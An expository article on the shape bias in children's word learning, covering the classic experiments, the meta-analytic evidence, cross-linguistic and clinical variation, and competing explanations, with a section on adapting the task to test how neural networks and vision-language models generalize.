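# Children's shape bias in word learning as a benchmark for how AI models generalize

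## How a new word is extended to new things, and how this is tested

The shape bias is the tendency to extend a name, or assign a category, by shape more than by color, texture, material or size. Young children show it when they learn nouns for solid objects. After hearing the name of one unfamiliar object, they usually give the same name to other objects of that shape. Developmental psychologists have studied this bias since the late 1980s, mainly to explain how children learn words from so little evidence. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since borrowed these experiments because neural networks face much the same problem of generalizing from limited examples to new cases.

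### One example, many extensions

Suppose a child hears an adult call a blue, fuzzy, U-shaped object a "dax". The child might decide that the word applies to everything U-shaped, everything blue, everything fuzzy, or only things that are all three. This single example fits all of these rules, so it doesn't help the child choose among them.

Suppose a rule for "dax" lists which of four properties (shape, color, texture and size) a thing must share with the first dax. Each property is either on the list or off it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, from "exact copies only" to "anything at all". A second dax with the same shape and size but a different color and texture would eliminate the twelve rules that require a match in color or texture, leaving four. Real rules need not be lists like this. If seven more objects are on the table, there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to divide them into daxes and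 other things, and any given object is a dax in exactly 64 of them. A learner who considered all 128 equally likely would have only a 50% chance of being right about any object, even after learning the right answers for the other six.

W. V. O. Quine posed a version of this puzzle that begins a step earlier, with what a word refers to. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist cannot tell from the scene alone whether the word means a rabbit, some part of a rabbit or something else. In *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991) argued that a child faces the same problem, because a new word might name an individual, an action, a part such as an ear, or a property of the thing in view, among countless other possibilities. As they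 read him, Quine conjectured that children at first group their experiences by overall perceptual similarity, and distinguish objects from substances only when they master the grammar of words such as "some" and "another". Soja, Carey and Spelke argued that the distinction guides children before they have that grammar. Both accounts give the child some prior basis for extending a word, since even Quine's requires a sense of which experiences resemble each other, and that sense favors some extensions over others.

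An *inductive bias* is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalization over others that fit its examples equally well. "Bias" is not a criticism here, since a learner without any could not generalize beyond its examples.

The learner, not the example, determines which feature a new word is extended by, and this is easiest to see when the learner is not human. In *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*, van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012) taught the word "dax" to Gable, a Border Collie who reliably knew the names of 43 toys. Gable's dax was light blue and furry. After ten minutes of practice, the experimenters laid out pairs of new objects, and Gable's owner told him to fetch the dax. When one object was the dax's size and the other was larger, he brought the one that matched in all ten trials. When one object had the dax's shape and the other had a different shape, he brought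 the one that matched in only one of eight trials. Some months later the experimenters left the dax with him for 39 days, after which he tended to go by texture instead. The study tested only one dog, and the size differences were larger than in the children's version of the test, which may have drawn his attention to size. Still, a child given much the same lesson would very probably have gone by shape.

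### The novel noun generalization task

Psychologists measure the shape bias with the *novel noun generalization task*, in which an unfamiliar object, the *exemplar*, gets an invented name and the learner says which other objects share that name. Yee, Jones and Smith (2012), in *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, ran a standard version with 55 children between 18 and 24 months old.

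Each child sat at a small table across from the experimenter and first practiced with familiar things, such as a flower and a spoon. The experimenter then showed the child an exemplar, which the researchers had built to resemble no familiar kind of object, named it ("This is a dax"), and set out three test objects. One had exactly the exemplar's shape but a different color and texture, one shared only its color, and one shared only its texture. The experimenter said "Show me the dax," and the child had to pick one. There were two exemplars, a "dax" and a "modi", each with two sets of test objects, and each set was used twice, for a total of eight trials. The position of the shape match varied between left, middle and right, so that a child who always reached to the same side would not seem to prefer shape. The researchers told parents, some of whom had the child on their lap, not to hint,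 and filmed them to check. They dropped three further children from the analysis because their parents had not complied.

The experimenter uses an invented name and a homemade object so that both are new to the child. Otherwise, the child could answer from memory of what people call such things, and the experimenter couldn't tell how the child extends a name from one example.

A child's choices show a preference only if they differ from what guessing would produce. With three test objects, a guessing child picks the shape match a third of the time, or between two and three times in eight trials. A guessing child would make six or more shape choices out of eight only about 2 percent of the time, so a child who does is probably not guessing. An average close to one third is harder to interpret, because it can come from children who guess or from children who are drawn to more than one property.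 *Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features* (Kenderla, Kim and Kibbe, 2023) addressed this by making one of the three test objects a distractor that matched the exemplar in neither of the properties under study. Guessing children should choose the distractor in about a third of trials, while children drawn to both properties should split their choices between the other two objects and avoid it.

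With two test objects, chance is 50 percent. Soja and colleagues used this format with 24 two-year-olds. In one trial the exemplar was a copper plumbing fixture, and the child chose between the same fixture in white plastic and some loose pieces of copper. When the wording gave no grammatical hint, the children chose the object of the same shape in 93 percent of trials like this one. In other trials the experimenters named a pile of a non-solid substance, such as hand cream, and the children chose the pile of the same shape reliably less than 50 percent of the time. This below-chance score means that the children were choosing by substance rather than guessing.

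Some experimenters ask a yes/no question about each object in turn ("Is this a dax?") instead of making the child choose. The results can differ, because a child who thinks none of the test objects is a dax can say so when asked yes/no questions. A forced choice makes the child pick one anyway, and the pick looks like a preference. Forced choice therefore measures which property outranks the others. Yes/no answers better show which objects the child thinks the word covers, though they are less reliable if the child tends to say yes.

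The choice of objects also affects the results. In *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format*, preschoolers preferred shape more strongly when the objects differed strikingly in both shape and texture, and answered at chance when neither difference was striking. Yee and colleagues add that the shape match in the standard task has exactly the same shape as the exemplar. The task therefore tests whether children use shape to decide what a name applies to, but not whether they could recognize the shape that a kitchen chair and an overstuffed armchair have in common.

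Children might choose by shape simply because shape catches the eye, so experimenters also show the same objects without naming any of them and ask which ones are alike. If the preference for shape weakens, the name contributed to it. Soja and colleagues ran such a control and found that children who heard no name did not produce the same pattern of choices. But the result depends heavily on how the experimenter words the question. In *How specific is the shape bias?*, Diesendruck and Bloom (2003) asked three-year-olds for an object of the same *kind* as the exemplar, and these children favored shape just as they did when extending a new name. Asking about likeness and asking about kinds can therefore support different conclusions about whether the bias belongs to words or to categories in general.

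### The first study

The task goes back to *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning* (Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones, 1988). *Reproducibility and a unifying explanation* (Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, 2019), a review that Smith co-wrote, reconstructs the reasoning behind it. Some researchers had proposed that children know from the start that nouns refer to objects. If so, even beginners should extend a new noun systematically, as adults do. Earlier work had suggested that the members of many everyday categories share a similar shape, so the experimenters predicted that children would choose objects by shape when they heard a name, and would choose less systematically when they did not.

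The participants were two- and three-year-olds, with adults for comparison. According to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*, the exemplar was a blue wooden U about two inches across, which the experimenter called a dax. Of the seven test objects, some kept the U shape but changed in size, some kept the shape and size but had a cloth surface or were made of sponge, and the rest kept the size and texture but changed in shape. The experimenters used both formats, asking whether a single object was a dax or which of two objects was a dax. Van der Zee and colleagues note that the original dax stayed in view throughout the paired version, so the children did not have to remember what it looked like.

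Children and adults extended the name to objects of the same shape, even when size and texture differed, and mostly rejected objects of a different shape. Smith and Pereira (2009), in *Shape, Action, Symbolic Play, and Words*, stress that children accepted same-shaped objects 100 times the size of the original as daxes. Van der Zee and colleagues instead report sizes in the ratio 1 to 1.25 to 4. An object four times as large in every dimension has 64 times the volume, not 100, so the two figures probably describe different test objects or different ways of measuring size. By either figure, the children extended the name despite an obvious difference in size.

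The 1988 study was weak evidence by present standards. Kenderla and colleagues give its sample size as 12, and Kucker and colleagues concede that neither the sample size nor the statistical power would be acceptable today. The main support for the finding is that many experimenters have repeated it, with many kinds of object and in several languages. These replications do not settle what the children were thinking, however. Yoshida and Smith (2003), in *Known and Novel Noun Extensions*, point out that a child who only matched shapes would choose the same objects in the 1988 test as a child who knew that an object's shape usually goes with its function and design, and hence with the kind of thing it is.

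### Putting the question to a machine

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Two kinds of network dominate the research on image recognition. A *convolutional network* starts with small patches of the image. Its first layers respond to edges and bits of surface, and later layers combine these over increasingly large areas. A *vision transformer* also divides the image into patches but can relate distant parts of the image from its first layers on. A *vision-language model* has learned from images and text together and can answer questions about pictures in words.

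None of these models can reach for an object, so researchers have adapted the task in three ways that are not equivalent.

The version of the test that can stay closest to the original objects uses no word. Researchers give the network a picture of an unfamiliar exemplar, then pictures of one object that matches it in shape and another that matches it in color or texture, and record the network's internal response to each. This response, the *representation*, is a long list of numbers. Two such lists *a* and *b* can be compared by their cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If the exemplar's list is closer to that of the shape match than to that of the other object, the trial counts as a choice by shape, and chance is again 50 percent. The method works on any network whose internal responses researchers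 can read. However, it most resembles the control condition in the children's experiments, where the exemplar is not named, because it measures which objects the network represents as similar. The result may also depend on which layer researchers read and how they measure closeness.

A second approach takes a classifier, a network that has learned to sort pictures into a fixed set of familiar categories, and gives it a *cue-conflict image*, which combines the shape of one familiar category with the texture of another. A picture might have the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. If the classifier answers "cat", it has gone by shape, and if it answers "elephant", by texture. The usual summary is the shape-bias score:

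shape-bias score = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network gave 30 shape answers, 50 texture answers and 20 answers that matched neither for 100 such images, it would score 30/80, or 37.5 percent. This test made it widely known that many networks rely on texture.

But a classifier that labels a picture of a cat with elephant skin is applying words it already knows, and children treat familiar and new words differently. Yoshida and Smith showed ambiguous objects to English- and Japanese-speaking three-year-olds and gave the objects familiar names. For example, some children heard a bowling pin called a bat, and others heard it called a carrot. The children extended a familiar name by shape if it belonged to a category that people organize by shape, but not if color or material also matters in that category. They extended invented names by shape. The classifier's answer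 may therefore show what it has learned about cats and elephants, but little about how it would extend a new word such as "dax".

Prompting is the closest match to the test given to children. The researcher gives a vision-language model a picture of the exemplar with the sentence "This is a dax", adds pictures of the test objects, and asks which of them is also a dax. The model has to use *in-context learning*, which means learning from the examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Most of the psychologists' precautions still apply. The researcher should vary the order of the pictures, since a model may favor the first option as a child may favor the left hand, and can show the same pictures without a name as a control. Testing a model also calls for new precautions. "Dax" has appeared in published accounts of the shape bias for decades, so a model may have read about the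 experiment, and a newly invented word is safer. A thousand prompts to one model are also closer to a thousand trials with Gable than to a test of a thousand children. They can show very exactly what one learner does, but not whether another, trained on other data, would do the same.

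## How strong children's shape bias is, and when it weakens

To judge whether a model generalizes like a child, researchers need to know what children do and how reliably they do it. The broadest estimate comes from Abdelrahim and Frank's *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*. They searched the published literature for word-extension experiments that set shape against another property and included children aged five or younger. They found 71 papers with enough detail to analyze, which yielded 486 results because many papers tested several age groups or kinds of object. They combined these results in a meta-analysis, a statistical average that gives more weight to more precise results. They also preregistered the work, putting their hypotheses and methods on record beforehand.

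### The average and the spread around it

The average effect was d = 0.55, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.74. In a forced-choice task,

d = (average share of shape choices − share expected by chance) / standard deviation of the children's scores

For yes/no questions, the numerator of d is how much more often children accept the shape match than the other matches. A d of 0 means no preference for shape. If children's scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.55 means about 71 percent of children score above chance.

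Because d depends on how much children differ from one another, the same d can correspond to very different percentages. In one experiment by Soja and colleagues, two-year-olds chose the shape match in 89 percent of trials with solid objects, where guessing would give 50 percent. Their published statistics imply a d of about 2.4. Potrzeba, Fein and Naigles (2015), in *Investigating the shape bias in typically developing children and children with autism*, instead measured how long toddlers looked at each of two objects on a screen. Typically developing 20-month-olds spent 55 percent of their looking time on the shape match when they had heard a name and 49 percent when they had not. That difference gives a d of 0.55, the same as the average across the literature.

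Results vary widely around the average. I², the share of the variation among results that sampling error cannot explain, was 0.95, so about 95 percent of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance in which children took part. In one of Abdelrahim and Frank's models, the average effect for Indo-European languages was 0.63, and the true effects of different papers varied around it with a standard deviation of about 0.72. If those effects follow a bell curve, roughly one paper in five studied a situation in which children had no preference for shape or preferred something else.

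Some of this spread is unsurprising, since 51 of the 486 results came from non-solid substances, for which nobody expects a shape bias. But when Abdelrahim and Frank left these out, a step they had not preregistered, the average rose only to 0.60 and I² stayed at 0.95. Age did not explain the spread either. The children were between 14 months and six and a half years old, and a model with the same effect at every age fitted as well as any model with an age trend. This is weak evidence that the bias does not change with age, because only 12 percent of the results came from children under two, and experimenters often adapt their tasks to the age group, which could hide a trend. Individual studies also disagree. In some, the preference for shape grows into adulthood, while in others three-year-olds show it more strongly than five-year-olds and adults.

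The average may also be too high. Small studies tended to report larger effects, as would happen if small studies with weak results went unpublished. But small studies might also differ from large ones in their methods, so Abdelrahim and Frank treat this pattern as a warning sign rather than proof.

### Objects, substances and animals

In Soja and colleagues' experiment with plumbing fixtures and hand cream, the solid objects had complicated shapes and the substances lay in plain heaps, so the children might simply have followed whichever property stood out. The researchers reversed this in a second experiment, using simple solid objects, such as pyramids and half eggs, and substances arranged in elaborate figures. Adults nearly always judged the substances' shapes to be more complex. The results hardly changed. Two-year-olds chose the shape match in 89 percent of trials with solid objects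 but only 32 percent with substances. For children about seven months older, the figures were 91 and 16 percent.

Each age group had 24 children, and every child did both kinds of trial, so differences between children or laboratories cannot explain the contrast. However, the test did not completely isolate shape, because the shape match also matched the exemplar in number, while the alternative often consisted of several pieces or piles. A child who thought of a dax as one whole thing would have had a reason besides shape to reject the pieces.

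Features that make an object look alive also affect how children extend its name. Kucker and colleagues review experiments in which some of the unfamiliar objects had eyes or shoes. English-speaking two-year-olds extended the names of these objects by shape, as they did with other objects. By three, they mostly extended the name of an object with eyes only to objects that matched it in both shape and texture. Japanese-speaking children already did this at two. Another experiment used a subtler cue, four short pipe cleaners that a child might see as legs. Japanese-speaking children accepted only objects that matched in both shape and texture, apparently because they took the objects for animals, while English-speaking children accepted anything of the same shape.

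The evidence on function is more mixed. In the studies that Abdelrahim and Frank review, preschoolers tend to go by shape even after an experimenter has told them what an object does, while older children are more likely to go by function. Yet *Beyond the Shape of Things* describes infants who learned through training to extend nouns by what the objects did. By 19 months they did the same with new words, while untrained infants favored shape. Infants can therefore use function much earlier than they usually do.

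### "A dax", "some dax" and no name at all

English grammar distinguishes count nouns, which take "a" and a plural ("a cup", "two cups"), from mass nouns, which do not ("some sand"). Imai and Mazuka (2007), in *Language-Relative Construal of Individuation Constrained by Universal Ontology*, tested how far this distinction affects people's choices between a shape match and a material match. They used three kinds of items from Imai and Gentner (1997). The complex objects were real tools and parts, such as a lemon juicer. The simple objects were plain solid lumps, such as a kidney-shaped piece of wax. The substances were things like sawdust, arranged in distinctive shapes.

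In one study, Imai and Mazuka gave no name and asked participants to show "what's the same as this". In another, half the participants heard "This is a dax" or a similar count noun, and the other half heard "This is some dax". The table gives the percentage of trials in which participants chose the shape match. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Participants and wording | Complex objects | Simple objects | Substances |
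|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking four-year-olds, no name | 57 | 45 | 32 |
| English-speaking four-year-olds, "a dax" | 89 | 84 | 41 |
| English-speaking four-year-olds, "some dax" | 59 | 46 | 20 |
| English-speaking adults, no name | 95 | 73 | 50 |
| English-speaking adults, "a dax" | 93 | 79 | 50 |
| English-speaking adults, "some dax" | 48 | 15 | 13 |
| Japanese-speaking four-year-olds, no name | 63 | 30 | 9 |
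| Japanese-speaking adults, no name | 80 | 27 | 17 |

When English-speaking children heard no name, their choices did not differ reliably from chance for any of the three materials. When they heard a count noun ("a dax"), they strongly preferred shape, but only for solid things. A mass noun ("some dax") removed that preference but did not make children reliably prefer material in solid objects. Adults were more flexible, because "some dax" turned their preference for shape in simple objects into a strong preference for material. They also favored shape in solid objects without hearing a name. Each group had only 12 to 15 people, and the children who heard names lived in a different state from those who did not. The contrast between "a" and "some" is more secure than the contrast between a name and no name, because Imai and Mazuka randomly assigned participants to the two wordings.

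Younger children seem to learn less from the grammar. Soja and colleagues introduced some objects with "a blicket" and some substances with "some stad", and used wording that gave no hint, such as "my blicket", for others. The hints made no difference to two-year-olds, who treated objects and substances differently even without them. By age three, the type of word clearly matters. *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992) summarizes experiments by Landau, Smith and Jones in which three-year-olds extended a count noun for an object by shape but an adjective by color or texture.

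Researchers still disagree about how much of the bias depends on hearing a name. *Seeing the Forest but Naming the Trees* cites several studies in which children, unlike adults, showed no shape bias when asked to find a match without hearing a name. But in *Attentional Learning Helps Language Acquisition Take Shape for Atypically Developing Children* (2015), typically developing children chose the shape match whether the experimenter named the object or merely described it. The wording of the request may also matter. In Diesendruck and Bloom's study, asking for the same *kind* of thing prompted shape matches as well as a new name did. But when Imai and Mazuka used that wording with twelve Japanese four-year-olds, the children answered much as others had when asked for the "same thing". The result of a no-name control may therefore not carry over to another wording or language.

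### How the experimenter asks

The format of the question alone can change how children extend the names of squashy objects. Kucker and colleagues describe an experiment in which children who had to pick one test object chose by shape, while children who answered yes or no about each object accepted both shape matches and material matches. The two groups were the same age, spoke the same language and had vocabularies of the same size.

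In Imai and Gentner's forced-choice test, Japanese-speaking children extended the names of simple objects by shape about half the time and by material the other half. This could mean that they saw both matches as equally good, or that they took the object sometimes for a thing and sometimes for a piece of stuff. To find out, Imai and Mazuka let 28 Japanese four-year-olds choose as many test objects as they liked. Japanese suits this test because its nouns do not show whether the speaker wants one thing or several. When the experimenter had named the exemplar, the children took both the shape match and the material match in only 4 percent of trials, compared with 32 percent when there was no name. The even split in the forced-choice test therefore came mostly from children settling on one reading each time rather than accepting both.

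Smaller details of an experiment also affect how much children rely on shape. Kucker and colleagues report that children who practiced by finding a matching rubber duck later favored shape more than children who practiced by finding more Play-Doh. Sixteen-month-olds in a highchair, where they usually eat applesauce and other soft foods, touched and smeared the materials more than children at a table did, and afterwards relied on material more often. According to *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format*, many studies have found that children are better at ignoring a striking but irrelevant shape when they can compare two or more examples of a category.

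### Other languages and ways of life

Of the 486 results in the meta-analysis, 405 came from English, 36 from Japanese, 19 from Chinese, and ten or fewer from each other language. Abdelrahim and Frank could therefore only compare Indo-European languages with all others, which grouped Japanese with Tsimane', a language of the Bolivian Amazon. The average effect was 0.23 lower outside the Indo-European group, but the difference was not statistically reliable. With so little data from most languages, this result cannot rule out large differences between particular ones.

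In the best-known direct comparison, Imai and Gentner tested Japanese and English speakers in four age groups, from early two-year-olds to adults. They introduced each new word without revealing whether it was a count noun or a mass noun. According to Imai and Mazuka's summary, both language groups extended names for complex objects by shape, and they differed most on simple objects. For simple objects, English speakers went by shape, with four-year-olds doing so in 91 percent of trials. Japanese children split about evenly between shape and material, and Japanese adults preferred material. For substances in distinctive shapes, Japanese speakers went by material and English speakers had no clear preference. The English speakers' result is hard to reconcile with the findings of Soja and colleagues, whose English-speaking children mostly chose by material even when the substances had elaborate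 shapes.

The adults in the table differed in the same way when no name was involved, while the two groups of four-year-olds were closer together on the simple objects. Imai and Mazuka conclude that speakers of both languages distinguish objects from substances, but that a language influences how its speakers see things near the border between the two. Adults seem to carry this habit over to tasks without naming. Chinese speakers may change similarly with age. In one study that Abdelrahim and Frank discuss, Mandarin-speaking three-year-olds went by shape, while four-year-olds and adults went by material.

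The largest departure from the English pattern is among the Tsimane', an Indigenous people who live mainly by small-scale farming and own fewer manufactured goods than most Americans. In *The origins of the shape bias*, Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues (2022) gave each participant a single trial with solid, homemade objects. Of 30 children at a museum in Boston, 60 percent chose the shape match, 33 percent the material match and 7 percent the color match. Of 37 Tsimane' children of about the same age, 32 percent chose shape, 43 percent material and 24 percent color. Guessing would give 33 percent for each.

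To check that the Tsimane' children were not guessing, the researchers ran two more experiments that included a distractor, an object with nothing in common with the exemplar. Only 7 percent of the children chose it in one experiment and 10 percent in the other, so most understood the task. When one object matched the exemplar in shape and another matched it in material, 64 percent chose the material match. When the choice was between shape and color, 57 percent chose the color match and 33 percent the shape match.

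Tsimane' adults leaned somewhat more towards shape, at 46 percent in one experiment and 41 percent in another, compared with 69 percent of American adults. But the American adults saw only photographs online, which may have made the materials less noticeable. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also point out that they introduced the word with the Tsimane' word for "one", which may not have ruled out a name for a material. The Tsimane' use canoes, machetes and cooking utensils, and the researchers expect them to extend the names of such things much as English speakers do. The experiments show only that the Tsimane' have a weaker tendency to go by shape alone when an unfamiliar object gives little sign of what it is for.

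### Late talkers and autistic children

Late talkers are children whose spoken vocabulary is well behind that of others their age. Kucker and colleagues cite two studies in which late talkers had a weak shape bias or even preferred texture. They also cite a later study in which late and early talkers both showed a robust shape bias for solid objects but differed on substances. They note that a preference for texture has repeatedly been found in some late talkers but is not typical of the group. Because an average can hide such children, *Capturing the Heterogeneity of Word Learners by Analyzing Persons* (2024) scores 32 late talkers and 32 typically developing children individually.

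The findings on autistic children conflict more sharply. Potrzeba and colleagues followed 32 autistic children, who averaged 33 months old at the start, and 35 typically developing children, who were 20 months old and had similar language skills. The researchers visited every four months and showed the children videos of an object, then of a shape match and a color match side by side. On all four visits when they saw the videos, the typically developing children as a group looked longer at the shape match if they had heard a name. The autistic children as a group did not do so on any of six visits, even when they were four and a half years old and had more than 100 nouns in their vocabulary.

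Potrzeba and colleagues stress that the autistic children varied, with 13 of the 32 showing the bias on more than half of their visits. About a third of children who looked at random on six visits would do the same, so this is not strong evidence for a separate subgroup. Autistic children who knew more words at the first visit showed a stronger shape bias at the second and sixth, which is better evidence that individuals varied.

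Belluck, Ahmed and Goldberg, in *Autistic children with vocabularies equivalent to non-autistic 2-year-olds*, reached a different conclusion. They tested 102 autistic preschoolers, and the 67 who understood and completed the task did as well as 31 non-autistic two-year-olds with equally large vocabularies. On this account, autistic children acquire the bias late because they acquire language late, and they have no special difficulty with shape. However, the researchers excluded the other 35 children, who had a quarter of the vocabulary of those included and more characteristics of autism. In Potrzeba and colleagues' task, unlike this one, the exemplar was no longer on the screen when the children had to choose where to look. The two studies may therefore disagree partly because they measured different abilities in different groups of children.

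### Lawful variation or too little data?

Kucker and colleagues see this variation as a finding about children, not a failure to replicate. They think a child's choice combines what the child has learned about words and things with every available cue, including the grammar, the material, the warm-up and the chair. In their view, when a small change in method alters the result, it reveals another cue that children use. They add that vocabulary size predicts the shape bias better than age does, and that children who know many names for solid materials, such as "chalk" and "ice", are less likely to go by shape. If so, children of the same age should differ in predictable ways.

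Abdelrahim and Frank accept that the variation may be systematic, but they find too little evidence in the literature to show it. Only five papers deliberately varied how complex the objects were, and only 38 results included a measure of the children's vocabulary. Across studies, the shape bias was weaker for mass nouns than for count nouns, but the difference was not statistically significant. Publication bias is a particular problem here. If small studies of, say, grammar are published only when they find that grammar makes a difference, the literature will contain many context effects that are really noise, and each will seem to support an account that can accommodate any such effect.

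This is a serious problem for Kucker and colleagues' position, because an explanation that can be adjusted to fit any result after the fact has not been tested. Their account would be more convincing if it predicted the results of new experiments. But the meta-analysis is also limited. Its comparison of count nouns with mass nouns is mostly between experiments that also differ in their objects, ages and procedures, and these differences can hide a real effect. Experiments that change only one thing avoid this problem. For this reason, the contrast between solid objects and substances is among the best-supported findings, and the effect of "a" and "some" on English-speaking four-year-olds also has good support. Comparisons between languages, cultures and clinical groups are less certain, because those groups differ in many ways at once.

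A benchmark for AI models should therefore include several conditions and report them separately. The older children in Soja and colleagues' study chose by shape in 91 percent of trials with objects and 16 percent with substances, which averages to about 54 percent. A model that guessed would score 50 percent, close to the children's average, without matching them in either condition. If a model chose by shape 90 percent of the time whatever the material, it would match the children on objects but fail badly on substances. The benchmark should also state whose answers it uses, in which language and with what wording, because a model that treats a kidney-shaped piece of wax as Japanese adults do would be wrong by the standard of English-speaking four-year-olds.

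## Why children favor shape

Psychologists have two main explanations of the shape bias. Linda Smith, Susan Jones and Barbara Landau developed the *attentional-learning account*, in which children acquire the bias from their early nouns. Most of these nouns name things that are similar in shape, so children learn to attend to shape whenever someone names an object. Paul Bloom defends the *shape-as-cue account*, in which children take nouns to refer to kinds of object and go by shape because things of the same kind usually have similar shapes.

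Both accounts predict that a child will choose the shape match in the standard task, but their predictions differ in other cases. If the bias is a learned link between naming and shape, it should appear only when someone names an object. It should also grow as children learn nouns, and knowing what an object is for should make little difference. If shape is evidence of kind, children should go by shape whenever they are thinking about kinds, with or without a name, and better evidence about an object's kind should override its shape.

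### Training infants to attend to shape

*Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2002) divides the learning process into four steps. A child first learns names for particular things, such as this ball and that cup. From several balls, the child learns that balls are round, which is a *first-order generalization* because it concerns one category. From balls, cups, spoons and other categories, the child learns that things with the same name tend to have the same shape, which is a *second-order generalization* because it concerns categories in general. Attending to shape then helps the child learn new nouns faster.

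If this is right, teaching infants the right nouns should produce a shape bias earlier than usual. Smith and colleagues tested this with sixteen 17-month-olds, who were too young to extend new nouns by shape reliably. They randomly assigned eight to weekly play sessions for seven weeks and gave the other eight no training. In the sessions, each child learned four invented names, each for two homemade objects that had the same shape but differed in size, color and texture. The experimenter spent five minutes on each pair and named each object at least ten times. Halfway through, the experimenter brought out an object of a different shape, said, for example, that it was not a "dax", and put it away. The training took about two hours and twenty minutes in total.

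In the eighth week, the researchers showed every child the training objects and asked for others with the same name. In the ninth week, they repeated the test with new names and with objects of new shapes, colors and textures. The children always chose among three objects, so chance was 33 percent.

A second experiment, with 24 children and six weeks of training, tested which parts of the training mattered. One group had the same lessons as before. Another played with the same pairs, but the experimenter never named them. A third group learned four names, two for objects of the same color and two for objects of the same texture. The table gives the percentage of trials in which children chose the shape match.

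| Group | Training objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, names for shapes | 88 | 70 |
| First experiment, no training | 36 | 34 |
| Second experiment, names for shapes | 66 | 65 |
| Second experiment, shapes without names | 62 | 32 |
| Second experiment, names for colors and textures | – | 34 |

The children who played with the pairs without hearing names learned something about shape, because they extended the names by shape when the experimenter later named the training objects, but they did not do the same with new objects. The children who learned names for colors and textures extended those names by the correct property in 67 percent of trials, but they also had no consistent preference with new objects. Only the children who had learned several names that were all based on shape acquired a shape bias.

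The training also seemed to help children learn words outside the laboratory. According to their parents' checklists, the trained children in the first experiment gained an average of 41 object names in eight weeks, compared with 14 for the untrained children. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned. The second experiment makes it less likely that the gains came from parents watching the weekly lessons and giving similar ones at home. Parents of the children who learned names for colors and textures heard just as much naming, but by the fifth session their children knew fewer object names than the children who had learned names for shapes.

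These results from four homemade categories are striking, but each group had only eight children, and the vocabulary counts came from parents who had seen the training. The effect on new objects is better supported than the size of the vocabulary gain because the researchers measured that effect directly and found it in both experiments.

The attentional-learning account requires a child to recognize the same shape in very different chairs before discovering that chairs share a shape. The standard task does not test this ability, so Yee and colleagues also tested whether children could recognize familiar things from "shape caricatures", gray foam models made of two to four simple blocks. They tested their 55 children once and followed another ten from 18 to 24 months of age. Children could recognize the caricatures before they began to extend new nouns by shape. This order fits an account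 in which children first learn the common shapes of familiar categories and then generalize across them, but it does not prove that one ability causes the other.

### Shape as evidence of kind

Many experiments have found no shape bias when nobody names the exemplar, which seems to favor the attentional-learning account. In *How specific is the shape bias?*, Diesendruck and Bloom argue that the experimenters often asked the wrong question. They asked children which object "goes with" the exemplar, and objects can go together without being of the same kind.

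Diesendruck and Bloom tested Hebrew-speaking two- and three-year-olds on three requests, giving each request to 14 to 16 children of each age. Three-year-olds chose the shape match in about 78 percent of trials when asked to extend a new name, 80 percent when asked for an object of the same kind, and 48 percent when asked what goes with the exemplar. For two-year-olds, the figures were 73, 78 and 35 percent. Guessing would give 33 percent, and the "goes with" choices did not differ reliably from guessing at either age.

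In another experiment, three-year-olds heard a fact about the exemplar and had to say which test object it was also true of. Some facts suggested what kind of thing the exemplar was, for example that it was for use in the kitchen. The children extended these facts to the shape match in about 68 percent of trials. Other facts were about the exemplar's own history, for example that the experimenter's uncle had given it to her. The children extended these to the shape match in 50 percent of trials, which was still above chance. Diesendruck and Bloom suggest that children who thought there must be a right answer fell back on shape, though they say they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

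These experiments are good evidence that, by the age of two and a half, the bias is not limited to naming. They are much weaker evidence about where it comes from, as Diesendruck and Bloom acknowledge. Their two-year-olds were on average two years and eight months old, so they had already had plenty of time to learn from nouns. They could have acquired the bias by learning names and later applied it to kinds more generally. Asking about kinds also does not always have the same effect as giving a name, as Imai and Mazuka found with Japanese four-year-olds.

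Children's beliefs about why someone made an object can also override its shape when they decide what to call it. In *Children's reliance on creator's intent in extending names for artifacts*, Diesendruck, Markson and Bloom (2003) showed three-year-olds two objects of the same shape and explained why they looked alike even though their maker intended them to be different kinds of thing. With this explanation, the shape bias disappeared. This is hard to explain if hearing a name simply draws children's attention to shape, because the explanation changed neither the name nor the objects' appearance.

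The importance of the maker's intention might also explain why experiments on function had conflicting results. In one experiment where children generalized names by shape rather than function, the functions were simple, such as wiping up water, and depended only on the objects' material. In another, where children went by function, the objects did something more specific, such as painting four parallel lines. An object is unlikely to do that by accident, so its function is better evidence of what its maker intended. Bloom proposed this explanation after the conflicting results were known, but Diesendruck and Bloom cite later experiments that support it.

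A later review, *The shape of thought* (2008), extends the shape-as-cue account, arguing that the bias emerges early and comes from children's general understanding of language and the world, not from learned associations between names and categories. The training experiments are the main difficulty for this position. If infants already believed that shape indicates kind, they should not have needed seven weeks of lessons to rely on shape when they heard a new name.

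### Training infants to attend to function

Even if children care about what kind of thing an object is, its function may be too difficult for them to rely on more. They can see an object's shape directly, but to understand its function they must follow an action over time, often one that involves a second object.

Cecilia Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues tested this explanation in *Beyond the Shape of Things* by adapting the training that Smith and colleagues had used. For seven weeks, twelve 17-month-olds learned names for groups of objects. The objects in each group did the same thing but differed in shape and color. "Kivs" cut Play-Doh, for example, and "daxes" picked up flowers with magnets. Twelve other infants played with the same objects but heard no names and saw no demonstrations.

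When both groups then heard new names for new objects, the trained infants chose the object with the same function in 58 percent of trials and the other infants in 40 percent. Only the trained group did reliably better than the 33 percent expected from guessing. Training can therefore redirect the bias, and infants of this age can understand function. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues conclude that children usually begin with shape because they can see it at once, while an object's function is apparent only when someone uses it.

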